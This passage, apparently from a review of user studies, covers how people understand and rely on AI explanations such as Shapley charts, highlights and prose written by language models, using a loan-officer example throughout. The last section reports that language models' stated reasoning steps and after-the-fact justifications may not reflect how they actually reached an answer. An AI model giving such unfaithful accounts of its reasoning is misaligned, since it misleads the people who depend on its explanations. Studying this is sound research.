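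The results with the explanation still on the screen are harder to interpret, because participants could get the right answer by adding up the signed bars without knowing why the model produced them. In an earlier round, 20 students thought aloud as they worked, and everyone who saw signed bars ended up roughly adding them. Rawshan and colleagues also excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check at the start, so the results may overstate how well an ordinary workforce would do.

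### The illusion of understanding

In 2002 Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday devices and natural phenomena, and lower their estimate after trying to explain them. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether Shapley values produce the same illusion.

Participants played private lenders on a fictional lending site. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk of default. The colour of each cell showed whether the fact in it had raised or lowered the estimate, and by how much. Participants could also load more requests, or change the details of an invented request and see the new estimate. Forty people did this with a moderator present over video, and 107 crowd workers did it alone.

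At each stage, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant knowing which features mattered more than others, and 7 meant knowing how much each value counted and how the features interacted.

| Average self-rating after | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing only the model's predictions | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
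| Predicting the model's output for eight questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their own results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Between the second row and the last, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the crowd workers lowered their rating. The crowd workers ended up less confident than before they saw any explanation. Their doubts were justified, because they got only 2.66 of the eight questions right on average. The moderated group averaged 2.85, and guessing would give 1.86.

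The final drop is weak evidence of an illusion by itself, since almost anyone would feel less confident after a bad mark. The moderated group's earlier drop is more convincing, because nearly half of them lowered their rating after trying to write down how the model worked, before anyone told them they were wrong. The crowd workers spent less time writing, and their ratings hardly changed at that stage.

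The experiment shows that a bank should not rely on officers' own reports that they understand a new system. Hase and Bansal similarly found that students' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. The experiment does not show whether the Shapley values helped people predict, because everyone saw them before the test.

### From a few cases to the whole model

Six people in the moderated group thought aloud while they explored the table. They tried to work out general rules, but each row explained only one loan. One participant decided that credit history affected the estimate independently of everything else, then loaded more requests and found one that contradicted this. Others remembered rules such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high risk", which left out features that had also affected those estimates.

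Some participants also assumed that a feature must always change the risk in the same direction, so that each additional dependent would raise it, or each would lower it. When they found a case that broke the pattern, they called the model illogical. All six realised that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much this mattered.

A loan officer could easily do the same with the toy model from the earlier sections. After seeing several charts that attribute 30 points to a missed payment, she might expect a missed payment to add 30 points for the next applicant too, even if that applicant has held a job for a long time and the missed payment adds only 20.

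### What a chart leaves out

People also make the opposite mistake of drawing conclusions about one person from a chart of the whole model. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. The participants saw explanations of models that predicted the risk of chronic disease. The models were simple enough for the explanations to be exactly right, so any mistakes came from the participants.

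For each explanation, participants judged one statement that the explanation showed to be true or false and one that it did not, answering "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For the first kind of statement, 68% of participants answered correctly when the explanation was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each feature overall. The figure was 53% for a counterfactual, a sentence giving changes that would have turned a high-risk prediction into a low-risk one, and 50% when participants saw the model itself as a formula or a decision tree.

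Participants did much worse on statements that the explanations gave too little information to judge. They did best with the counterfactual explanation, but still got only 39% right, when guessing would give 33%. For example, the bar chart showed that the model relied on body mass index and insulin, but not whether higher values raised or lowered the predicted risk. Many participants still judged whether increasing both would raise it.

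People who were good at reading what an explanation contained were no better at recognising what it left out. Those who read too much into the bar chart were more confident than those who did not, so an officer's confidence does not reliably show whether she has drawn conclusions the evidence doesn't support.

The test may exaggerate the problem. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average, less often than if they had picked at random. Some may have avoided it because it sounded like admitting they had not understood. But a loan officer who has to reach a decision may be just as reluctant to conclude that her chart does not answer the question.

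### Reading an attribution as a cause

*Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP* (Collaris, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mistake with charts of Shapley values for a single prediction. Across two experiments, 546 people with at least a bachelor's degree looked at explanations of predicted Boston house prices. Two questions asked what would happen to the predicted price if a certain feature increased. The chart did not contain enough information to tell, but 91% of participants said the price would rise or fall.

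Collaris and colleagues suspect that people relied on common sense. Crime makes a neighbourhood less attractive, so people may have assumed that more crime would lower the prediction. But a model does not have to follow common sense, and the same feature can raise the prediction for some houses and lower it for others, as the age of the homes did in Goldstein and colleagues' model of Boston prices.

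A loan officer who made this mistake might tell an applicant that paying off his credit card would add 11 points to his score. The score could actually rise by more or less than that, or even fall. She might also conclude that paying off the card would make him more likely to repay the new loan. The house-price experiments give no direct evidence about this second mistake, because their questions were only about the model's prediction.

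Participants who said they knew more about AI found the charts more informative, but their answers were slightly less accurate overall.

### Misreading the baseline

The −11 for credit use on the officer's chart is a comparison with the average applicant, but she could easily mistake it for a fixed penalty or a share of the applicant's score. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) found that most participants could identify the most important feature in an explanation, but few could say what its number meant.

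The experiment used QCancer, a tool that estimates a patient's risk of cancer from their symptoms and history. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read about fictional patients and saw two kinds of explanation, both using a healthy 40-year-old as the baseline. One was a bar chart of Shapley values. The other, called Occlusion-1, showed how the risk would change if one feature returned to its healthy value and everything else stayed the same. Half of the participants saw Occlusion-1 as a chart and half as a list of sentences.

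Participants then had to choose the correct definition of the percentages from four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. A description above each explanation had just given the answer in similar words. For the Shapley values, the estimated success rate was about 32% among the public and 24% among the medical students. For Occlusion-1, it was about 24% among the public and 39% among the medical students. Only the 39% was clearly better than guessing.

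One of the wrong options makes the result for Shapley values look worse than it is. It described a percentage as the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature, which is close to what a Shapley value means when the baseline patient has almost no risk. A person who chose it would have misunderstood less than one who thought the number was the average risk for patients with that feature.

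Occlusion-1 has a simpler definition, but people can misread it too. Someone who had learned to add up Shapley values would get a meaningless total if they did the same with Occlusion-1 effects. For example, the tool estimated a 31.9% risk for a 65-year-old smoker with difficulty swallowing. The explanation attributed 30.8 percentage points to the difficulty swallowing, 28.7 to age and 22.1 to indigestion. The six displayed effects add up to 108 percentage points, even though one of them, body mass index, lowered the risk by 2.2. The total is so high because the other five features interact strongly, and removing any one of them lowers the risk substantially.

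### Reading partial dependence plots

Xuan and colleagues also tested a coloured map, similar to a partial dependence plot, that showed how one person's predicted risk would change as two features varied and the others stayed the same. Participants understood it better than any other explanation, and 85% correctly judged whether a certain change would alter the prediction. Non-experts can therefore read a prediction off this kind of plot.

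However, they also tended to conclude that the two features on the axes were the most important for that person, although the researchers had picked those two at random from the features the model used. A bank that shows its officers a plot of credit use could similarly lead them to think that credit use matters most.

A partial dependence plot is easier to misread, because it shows an average that may not describe any real applicant. The experiment did not measure how many people would mistake that average for the effect on one applicant, since its plot described only one person.

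Familiarity with charts may also make people too confident that they understand them. Rago and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Szymanski and colleagues in which lay people preferred visual explanations to written ones but often misinterpreted the visual ones.

### Placebo explanations

A placebo explanation looks like a real one but contains no useful information about the model's reasoning. Researchers use it to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all. Chromik and colleagues did not test one, so the colours and the extra time might account for the increase in crowd workers' self-ratings from 4.33 to 4.75.

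In a small laboratory study from 2019, Eiband and colleagues gave people nutrition advice with a real explanation, a placebo explanation or no explanation. Trust was similar with the placebo and the real explanation. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), Dinu, Bigham and Kolter used a placebo in a much larger experiment on feature attributions. They found that real attributions were only marginally useful for the task and sometimes led to worse decisions.

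Given these results, a bank that compares a screen with explanations to one without should also test a placebo explanation. Otherwise it could mistake the appeal of a more detailed screen for an improvement in understanding. Attributions can still be informative, since people in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment learned from them.

### Attention displays

The evidence on highlighted words is weaker because it concerns how helpful people found them rather than what they understood. Carvallo and colleagues (August 2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 articles by type of study, such as randomised trial or systematic review. The display showed a model's suggested type with its probability, and in most conditions also marked words according to their attention weights.

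The experts rated the marked words between 1.57 and 2.58 out of 5 on average, depending on the type of article and style of display. They rated the stated probability above 4 for every type of article. They preferred a shaded background or darker text to bars under the words, even though people can usually judge the length of a bar more precisely than a shade of colour. The shaded background also required the least mental effort. But the experts felt least frustrated, and thought they performed best, when the display marked no words.

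With only five participants, one person's taste could change these averages considerably. The model was also very accurate, scoring 0.97 out of 1 on the usual measures, so the highlights may have had little to add to its suggestion and probability. The experts did not have to predict the model's output or say what the highlights meant, so they could have understood the highlights and still found them unhelpful.

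### What reduces misreading

Showing the direction of each feature's effect seems to help. In Rawshan and colleagues' experiment, people who saw signed bars all used them in the same sensible way, but people who saw unsigned scores used several strategies. One student treated the scores as facts about the wine and predicted one type whenever acidity had a higher importance score than alcohol. Another found the scores confusing and went back to ignoring them. The researchers estimated from people's answers that they ignored the scores in 22% to 35% of the sessions with importance scores, depending on the dataset.

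More elaborate charts do not seem to help. Collaris and colleagues compared plain bars showing Shapley values with a waterfall plot, the kind of stepped chart the loan officer has, and a force plot, which puts all the positive and negative contributions on one line, pointing in opposite directions. People did equally well with plain bars and the waterfall plot, even on questions about adding contributions together, which the waterfall plot is supposed to make easier.

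Participants did worse with the force plot, though mainly when it was the first chart they saw. Redesigning the waterfall and force plots to read in a more natural order made little difference. The bank could replace the officer's chart with plain bars without losing much, but it should not expect her to understand the model better.

People can find written explanations clearer without understanding them better. In Rago and colleagues' study, members of the public rated their understanding of the Occlusion-1 explanations, on a scale from 0 to 10, at 6.55 when they were written as sentences and 5.49 when the same information was shown as a chart. They rated their understanding of the Shapley chart at 5.62. The medical students rated the two versions of Occlusion-1 about equally. For trust, content seemed to matter more to the students, who trusted the Occlusion-1 chart more than the Shapley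 chart.

Adding context has had mixed results. In *Making SHAP Rap* (2021), Chromik added plots of how each fact had affected predictions for many other loans, along with warnings about unusual cases and short written notes. Sixteen people explored this display for 10 to 15 minutes. Six then predicted the model's output less accurately than random guessing would have, even though they could still consult the plots. Another six rated their understanding highly and predicted it well. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the additions helped.

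Training can also change how people feel about an explanation, but that change doesn't show that they understand it. In *Remember Non-Specialists?*, Nneke, Crockett and Latham (2024) gave non-specialists one training session on SHAP. Afterwards, they trusted SHAP explanations of a cancer diagnosis more than explanations based on similar examples, but 81% thought the examples were more useful.

Testing people and showing them their mistakes seems more promising. In Chromik and colleagues' first study, 85% of the moderated group and 69% of the crowd workers agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant said he would understand the model much better if he could repeat the task. The researchers did not test whether repetition helps, but a bank could easily do so by having its officers predict the scores of past applicants every few weeks.

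Some evidence also suggests that people understand a model better when they can change the inputs and see what happens. Xuan and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which interactive explanations improved people's tested understanding of a university admissions system. Chromik and colleagues' participants had a similar feature and still did poorly, so changing inputs does not reliably teach people how a whole model works. It is better suited to answering specific questions, such as how the score would change if the applicant used less credit.

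## Experiments on whether explanations improve reliance on advice

A loan officer can correctly read a chart explaining a recommendation and still follow wrong advice or reject right advice. To test whether explanations reduce these errors, researchers give people a task and a system's recommendations, show explanations to only some participants, and compare the groups' decisions. Most participants were lay people recruited online, who judged things like reviews, house prices and photographs.

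### Why a gain in accuracy can hide over-reliance

As the earlier example of 100 applicants showed, people can make more good decisions simply by accepting more advice. How much they gain depends on how often the system is right. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and people follow 70% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. They make 56 correct decisions by following right advice and 10 by overriding wrong advice, for a total of 66.

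If an explanation raises the two rates to 80% and 60%, the score rises to 64 + 8 = 72. But the gap between the rates, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, is still 20 percentage points.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Score if the system is right in 80 cases | Score if it is right in 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 50% | 66 | 60 |
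| Explanation that makes people accept more | 80% | 60% | 72 | 60 |
| Explanation that helps people tell right from wrong | 80% | 40% | 76 | 70 |

With a system that is right only half the time, the apparent benefit in the second row disappears. In general, if p is the share of cases the system gets right, r the share of right advice that people follow and w the share of wrong advice that they follow, the score is

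100 × [ p × r + (1 − p) × (1 − w) ]

If r and w both rise by d, the score changes by 100 × d × (2p − 1) points. The change is 6 points in the example and zero at p = 0.5, and it is negative when the system is wrong more often than right.

Bansal and colleagues listed eight early experiments in which explained advice had improved people's results, but people with the system never did better than the system alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, about loan defaults, people with help closed 68% of the gap between their unaided performance and the model's. When the system is that much better than the person, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

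Reporting the two rates separately is better, but a person can still agree with right advice by coincidence. Suppose the system is right in 80 cases, and the officer, deciding alone first, gets 60 of them right. After seeing the advice, she corrects 4 of her 20 mistakes. She has then followed 80% of the right advice, mostly by giving answers she had already reached alone. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed measuring relative AI reliance, the share of such mistakes that a person corrects after seeing right advice, which is 4/20 or 20% here. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, is how often she kept her answer when she was right and the system was wrong. Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of their 22 experiments used the first measure and 9 used the second.

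A person can also rely on a system the right amount but in the wrong cases. Suppose the officer and the system disagree about 20 applicants, and the system is right about 12 of them. If she follows it for 12 applicants picked at random and keeps her own decision for the other 8, she can expect 10.4 correct decisions (12 × 0.6 + 8 × 0.4). She would get 12 right if she always followed it, and all 20 if she followed it in only the 12 cases where it is right.

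*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two sources of error. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two may need different remedies. Someone who misjudges how good the system is might only need to know its accuracy, whereas someone who cannot tell when it is wrong might need a better display or a stronger incentive to look closely.

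The distinction also explains how the people who score 72 in the 100-case example can over-rely on the system by the usual definition, yet follow it too little overall. They accept 12 wrong recommendations, which that definition counts as over-reliance, but they would score 80 if they accepted every recommendation.

### A transparent model whose errors were harder to notice

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In the four experiments of the final version (2021), 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features.

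Participants saw either the model's weights and its prediction or only the prediction. The model used either two features, floor area and the number of bathrooms, or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation differed. The weights were the model itself, so any harm from showing them could not be due to an unfaithful explanation.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time. Then, for each of twelve new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

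People who saw the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions best. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model followed that one, although following it would have helped them. Bansal and colleagues report that the average error in this research was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model, and $200,000 for the model alone. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the weights did less to correct the model's mistake than people who did not.

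The second experiment used lower prices, typical of the United States as a whole, and gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated each price before they saw the model's prediction and again afterwards. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (model's prediction − first estimate)

Someone who raises their estimate from $800,000 to $900,000 after the model predicts $1,200,000 has moved a quarter of the way to the prediction, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. Seeing the weights of a simple model did not meaningfully change this number. However, people who saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself in those experiments,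 and that estimating the price first made them look at it.

The fourth experiment tested whether the extra information had overloaded participants by showing some of them a note that pointed out the unusual apartments. Without the note, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model. The note almost eliminated this difference, which supports the overload explanation.

This is good evidence that even a perfectly faithful explanation can make errors harder to catch, because the result recurred in large experiments with preregistered hypotheses. However, it covers only one kind of error, where the model predicts too high a price because a case is unusual. A bank could have the officer's screen flag applicants who are unlike those in the training data, which might help her more than another chart.

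### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people beyond a score showing how confident the model is. Participants judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from a law school admission test. The researchers selected cases on which the system was about as accurate as people, so that people and the system could correct some of each other's mistakes. The system was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions.

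Each group had about 100 people, who earned a bonus for correct answers. One group saw the recommendation and the confidence score. Other groups also saw highlights on the words LIME identified as most important. For the test questions, the researchers found no automatic method that produced reasonable explanations, so one researcher wrote short ones based on a preparation book.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% when they saw the confidence score and 88% when they saw the score and highlights. In all three tasks, people with the system did better than people or the system alone, but no kind of explanation was significantly better than the confidence score by itself.

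For beer reviews and test questions, explaining the recommended answer helped people when the system was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But for book reviews, the highlights improved people's accuracy by 5% on the system's mistakes. Most people could recognise these mistakes on their own, and they may have learned to ignore the system after seeing several obvious ones.

The researchers also tried highlighting words for the opposite verdict whenever the system was unsure. People agreed with the system less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Highlights chosen by hand by one of the researchers were not significantly better than LIME's.

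The same experiment shows why a confidence score is hard to improve on. When the researchers split the 50 reviews into halves by the system's confidence, 7 of its 8 mistakes fell in the less confident half. The system was therefore wrong on 28% of the reviews in that half and 4% in the other. A person could use the score alone to tell which recommendations were more likely to be wrong, whereas LIME's highlights don't show this directly.

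Guo and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that an explanation gives no new information to an ideal decision-maker who already has the case and the recommendation, because it is calculated from them. The same is true of a confidence score that the model calculates from the case. Either can still help a real officer with limited time, but the score is a single number that bears directly on whether to accept the advice.

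A confidence score is useful only if it matches how often the system is right. Bansal and colleagues' system initially produced poor scores, which they had to correct using separate data. In an experiment with loan applications, Cau (2025) found that high confidence significantly increased reliance on the system and reduced mental effort, which would be dangerous if the model were confident and wrong. Raees and Papangelis (April 2026) list uncertainty displays and feature-based explanations among the measures that had no effect on appropriate reliance. A confidence score is therefore a sensible baseline for judging explanations, but it does not reliably prevent over-reliance.

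### Other evidence on highlighted features

In 2020 Carton and colleagues had people judge whether online comments were toxic, with advice from an imperfect model. Highlighting the words behind the model's prediction did not significantly change people's accuracy or how often they agreed with the model. In Cau's more recent experiment on loans, explanations based on features did not improve accuracy either.

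Explanations can change how people think about a task even when they do not improve decisions. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied lay people in an investment game and real-estate professionals who estimated apartment prices. Feature-based explanations changed how much weight people gave to each piece of information, and some of these changes carried over to related tasks. People adopted the model's weighting more readily when it fitted what they already believed, so an explanation could strengthen a misconception. For example, a loan officer who already distrusts applicants with new jobs might penalise them more heavily after seeing a few explanation charts, including in decisions for which she has no model score.

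In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) make the most sweeping negative claim about heatmaps. They divided 180 students with no background in machine learning into nine groups. All the students saw photographs of birds with a neural network's predictions. Five groups also saw heatmaps of the important parts of each image, three saw other kinds of explanation, and one saw none. The students then judged which new images the network would classify correctly.

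None of the heatmap groups did significantly better than the group without explanations. Two alternatives worked better than the heatmaps. One measured how much a familiar concept, such as stripes, mattered to a prediction, and the other showed how the image would have to change for the network to give a different answer. On a scale from 0 to 9, students rated the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 for usefulness and the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4.

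The title is a stronger claim than the experiment can support. "Attention" here means heatmaps from methods such as LIME and gradients, not the attention weights that Jain and Wallace had criticised. Akula and Zhu also use "reliance" to mean the ability to predict when the network will be right. This ability should help someone decide when to follow advice, but the students made no decisions with the network's help. With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

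### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

The most convincing positive results come from experiments with maze-solving tasks. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit of getting the answer right, so over-reliance on machines is not inevitable.

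Suppose someone earns a bonus for each correct answer and believes that a system is right 80% of the time. If she accepts its advice unchecked, she expects to earn the bonus 80% of the time. A reliable check would raise that to 100%, so checking is worth a fifth of the bonus. If the bonus is 50 cents, she should be willing to make an effort worth up to 10 cents, but if it is one cent, almost any effort is too much. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easy enough to be worthwhile.

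In five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated system suggested an exit and was normally right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the suggested exit. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small mazes (10 by 10 squares), the highlighted path did not reduce over-reliance. People could solve these mazes easily, so the path saved them little effort. In medium mazes (25 by 25), the researchers predicted a reduction but found no clear one. In large mazes (50 by 50), the path reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate.

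The form of the explanation mattered too. When the system described the path in words such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong advice as often as they did without any explanation, but they never accepted it when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. This result comes from only 15 people, each of whom saw three wrong suggestions.

In another of the studies, 114 people solved large mazes, half of them for a bonus of one cent each and half for 50 cents. They over-relied less when more money was at stake, and the highlighted path again reduced over-reliance. This supports the idea that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the benefit. For a loan officer, however, much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on the applicant or the bank. Unless her employer rewards careful checking, she may not have enough reason to do it, even when the stakes are high for others.

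The mazes were also an ideal case, because every wrong suggestion came with visible proof of the error, a path that ran through a wall. A chart of Shapley values contains no such proof, since the arithmetic on the officer's screen adds up to 43 whether or not 43 is a sensible score.

### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations lead to complementary performance only to the extent that people can use them to verify the recommendation. For example, people can check a highlighted route through a maze by following it, without a long search for their own. Similarly, a quotation from a trusted source can confirm the answer to a factual question.

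Faithfulness therefore matters little for a single decision of this kind, because a valid route proves that the exit is right even if the system chose it in a different way. A route through a wall shows that the explanation is bad, but it does not show that the exit is wrong, since there may be another, valid route to it.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier experiments:

| Could people verify the advice from the explanation? | Results | Complementary performance |
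|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | In all 5 |
| No | 24 | In 3, but recommendations with confidence scores achieved it without explanations too |

The five successes are the maze studies and four experiments on answering questions, in which the explanations were written reasons or supporting text. None used an ordinary chart of feature importance. The pattern fits the theory perfectly, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published. The test would be stronger if an independent group classified new experiments before their results were known.

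Both accounts explain many of the negative results. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds to judge a review, so checking the highlights could save them little time. The same is probably true of judging toxic comments. In the apartment experiments, the model's weights showed how it had arrived at a price but gave no way to check whether the price was right.

Neither account fully explains why explanations sometimes make reliance worse. People could ignore an explanation that does not help them check the advice, and behave as they would have without it. Yet Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that visible weights made errors harder to notice, and Bansal and colleagues found that highlights and written reasons could persuade people to accept wrong answers. Overload and persuasion therefore seem to be separate effects. They do not always occur, since the hard-to-follow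 directions in the maze experiment did not increase over-reliance.

Cau's loan experiment may be a counterexample to the verification account. Participants who saw counterfactual explanations made more accurate decisions than other groups, even though knowing what would change the model's answer doesn't verify whether someone will repay a loan. But these explanations also increased reliance on the system when it was right. If they increased acceptance of wrong advice as well, the improvement could have the same cause as the rise from 66 to 72 in the 100-case example. Higher accuracy than other groups is also a weaker result than complementary performance, the subject of Fok and Weld's account.

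The verification account implies that the loan officer's chart will rarely help her decide whether a score is right, because the loan's outcome isn't known yet. But she can check some of the facts behind the score. If the chart shows that a recent credit application took off 4 points, she can ask whether the applicant made one. This could catch a mistake in the data, but not a bad prediction from correct data.

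### Making people decide first

Designers can also force people to think before they accept advice. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of doing this, called cognitive forcing functions, in a task about the nutritional content of meals. In one, people had to make their own decision before they saw the system's, and in another they had to wait for the advice. These measures reduced over-reliance compared with showing only an explanation.

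Forcing also had drawbacks. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, it reduced people's reliance on right advice as well as wrong, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A bank that chose its screen based on officers' preferences could therefore pick one that leads to more mistakes.

Whether forcing improves decisions depends on how accurate the system is. In the 100-case example, suppose forcing lowers the share of right advice that people follow from 70% to 60%, and the share of wrong advice from 50% to 40%. If the system is right in 80 cases, the number of correct decisions falls from 66 to 60. If it is right in 50 cases, the number stays at 60. With an accurate system, forcing helps only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice much more than acceptance of right advice. At 80% accuracy, the reduction for wrong advice must be more than four times as large.

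Still, the evidence for forcing is better than for most alternatives. Raees and Papangelis list it, along with offering a second opinion, among the few measures that improve appropriate reliance. The improvement in the third apartment experiment is also consistent with a benefit from forcing, although it comes from comparing separate experiments.

Deciding before seeing the advice can itself reduce over-reliance. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants had to decide first because researchers needed an initial decision to measure reliance. In many real systems, however, the score appears as soon as the officer opens the file, so these experiments may understate how often people follow wrong advice at work.

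### Differences in people's appetite for thinking

Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing was more helpful to people who enjoy hard thinking, a trait that psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. This raises the concern that forcing does least for the people who most need it.

Results for explanations are less clear. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that the benefit of a highlighted path in large mazes would depend on need for cognition (how much a person enjoys thinking), but found no such effect. An unplanned analysis of medium mazes suggested that the path made less difference to people with a high need for cognition, perhaps because they checked the advice anyway. Cau compared people with low and high need for cognition in the loan task and found no significant difference in accuracy or mental effort. A bank would have little reason to use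 a need-for-cognition questionnaire to choose which screen a loan officer sees.

### When the explanation is wrong

A system can give the right answer with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, tested all four combinations of right and wrong answers and explanations with 136 people who identified birds in photographs. An initial test classified 83 of them as experts and 53 as non-experts. Each person named the species in 12 photographs, then saw a system's answer with an explanation and could change their own answer.

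Participants were given either a sentence about the bird's appearance or the three most similar photographs from the training data, rather than a feature attribution. The researchers called an explanation correct if it matched the species the system named, even if that species was wrong. For each participant, the system was right in half of the cases, and the explanation was correct in half of the cases where the system was right and half of those where it was wrong.

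Incorrect explanations reduced non-experts' accuracy most when the explanations were photographs. Non-experts shown photographs reached 49.33% accuracy when the explanations were correct and 36.67% when they were incorrect. With sentences, accuracy was 48.81% and 42.86%, respectively. The error is easy to miss when a sentence mentions a grey head on a bird without one, but three photographs of different species look suspicious at once. People who noticed that the species differed sometimes rejected a correct answer.

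Correct explanations of wrong answers made experts more likely to abandon a right answer. When the system named the wrong bird, experts who had been right kept their own answer 57% of the time if the three example photographs did not match the system's answer, but only 29% of the time if they did.

Even so, the experts with the system did better than either the experts or the system alone. The experiment cannot show whether explanations contributed to this, because every participant saw an explanation. Spitzer and colleagues tested 18 hypotheses and used a 10% significance level, so the smaller differences between subgroups could be due to chance.

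Highlights can mislead in a similar way. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults in pictures of chocolate products. Highlights in the wrong place were sometimes worse than none, especially when the system's decision was likely to be right. Some people seem to have taken a highlight with no fault in it as evidence that the product was fine. They may not have realised that a system can make the right decision but explain it badly. A bank could tell its officers this during training, though the experiment did not test whether such a warning helps.

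### Felt responsibility

An explanation may also affect who feels responsible for the decision. If the officer sees the system as a competent colleague who has given its reasons, she may feel less need to check. Matschak and colleagues examined this in an experiment with 200 people, published in June 2026 as *Unveiling the hidden layer*.

Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. They gave their own answer, saw the system's, and then made a final decision. About half also saw a SHAP explanation. The model was normally 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it wrong half the time. Participants received no feedback on their answers. Afterwards, they rated how transparent and competent the system seemed, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

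On average, people changed 0.6 wrong answers to right ones and 1.0 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the advice. Deciding first therefore did not protect them completely. People who rated the system as more competent or more responsible made more of the harmful changes. When Matschak and colleagues took these two ratings into account, people who found the system more transparent made fewer harmful changes. Their statistical model splits the link between perceived transparency and harmful changes into three parts:

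| Part of the link | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the system's competence | +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the system | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The researchers conclude that transparency has a useful effect, but that greater trust and a shift in responsibility outweigh it. This is plausible, but only the presence of explanations was randomly assigned. Participants gave their ratings in a questionnaire after the task, and having just followed the system's advice many times might have led them to hold it more responsible. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful changes was only 0.105, which could be due to chance in a group of 200.

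Matschak and colleagues suggest that screens remind people that the final decision is theirs, or require them to justify changing their own answer to match the system's. They did not test either measure. A bank could test the reminder by showing it to a random half of its officers and recording how often each group follows deliberately wrong advice in training cases.

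## Experiments on explanations written by language models

Since 2023, researchers have tested prose explanations written by a language model in place of charts. The loan officer's screen might read: "The score is 43, below the threshold of 50. The applicant already uses much of his available credit and recently applied for more, although he repays on time."

Two very different systems can produce explanations written by a language model. In a prose rendering, the bank's usual model calculates the score, SHAP divides it among the features, and a language model puts those numbers into words. In a self-explanation, the language model reads the applicant's file, makes the prediction itself and gives a reason for it.

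A prose explanation can be faithful to the SHAP values, and anyone who has the list of −11, −4 and +6 can check it. But the text may misstate a number, reverse a direction, leave out a feature or add something not in the numbers. A list of contributions makes a dull story, which encourages additions. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes the aim as a plausible summary of why and how the most important features contribute, but SHAP values give only how much each one contributes.

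To be faithful, a self-explanation would have to match the calculations inside the language model, and the officer has no list of numbers to compare it with. If the model writes its reason after its answer, it can produce a fluent argument for whatever answer it gave. Reasoning models write intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps can influence the answer. But *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which such steps did not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

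Readers don't seem able to tell a model's actual intermediate steps from a justification written afterwards. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people saw answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. They rated its actual intermediate steps as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 56.5% of cases, compared with 83.0% for justifications that a different model had written afterwards.

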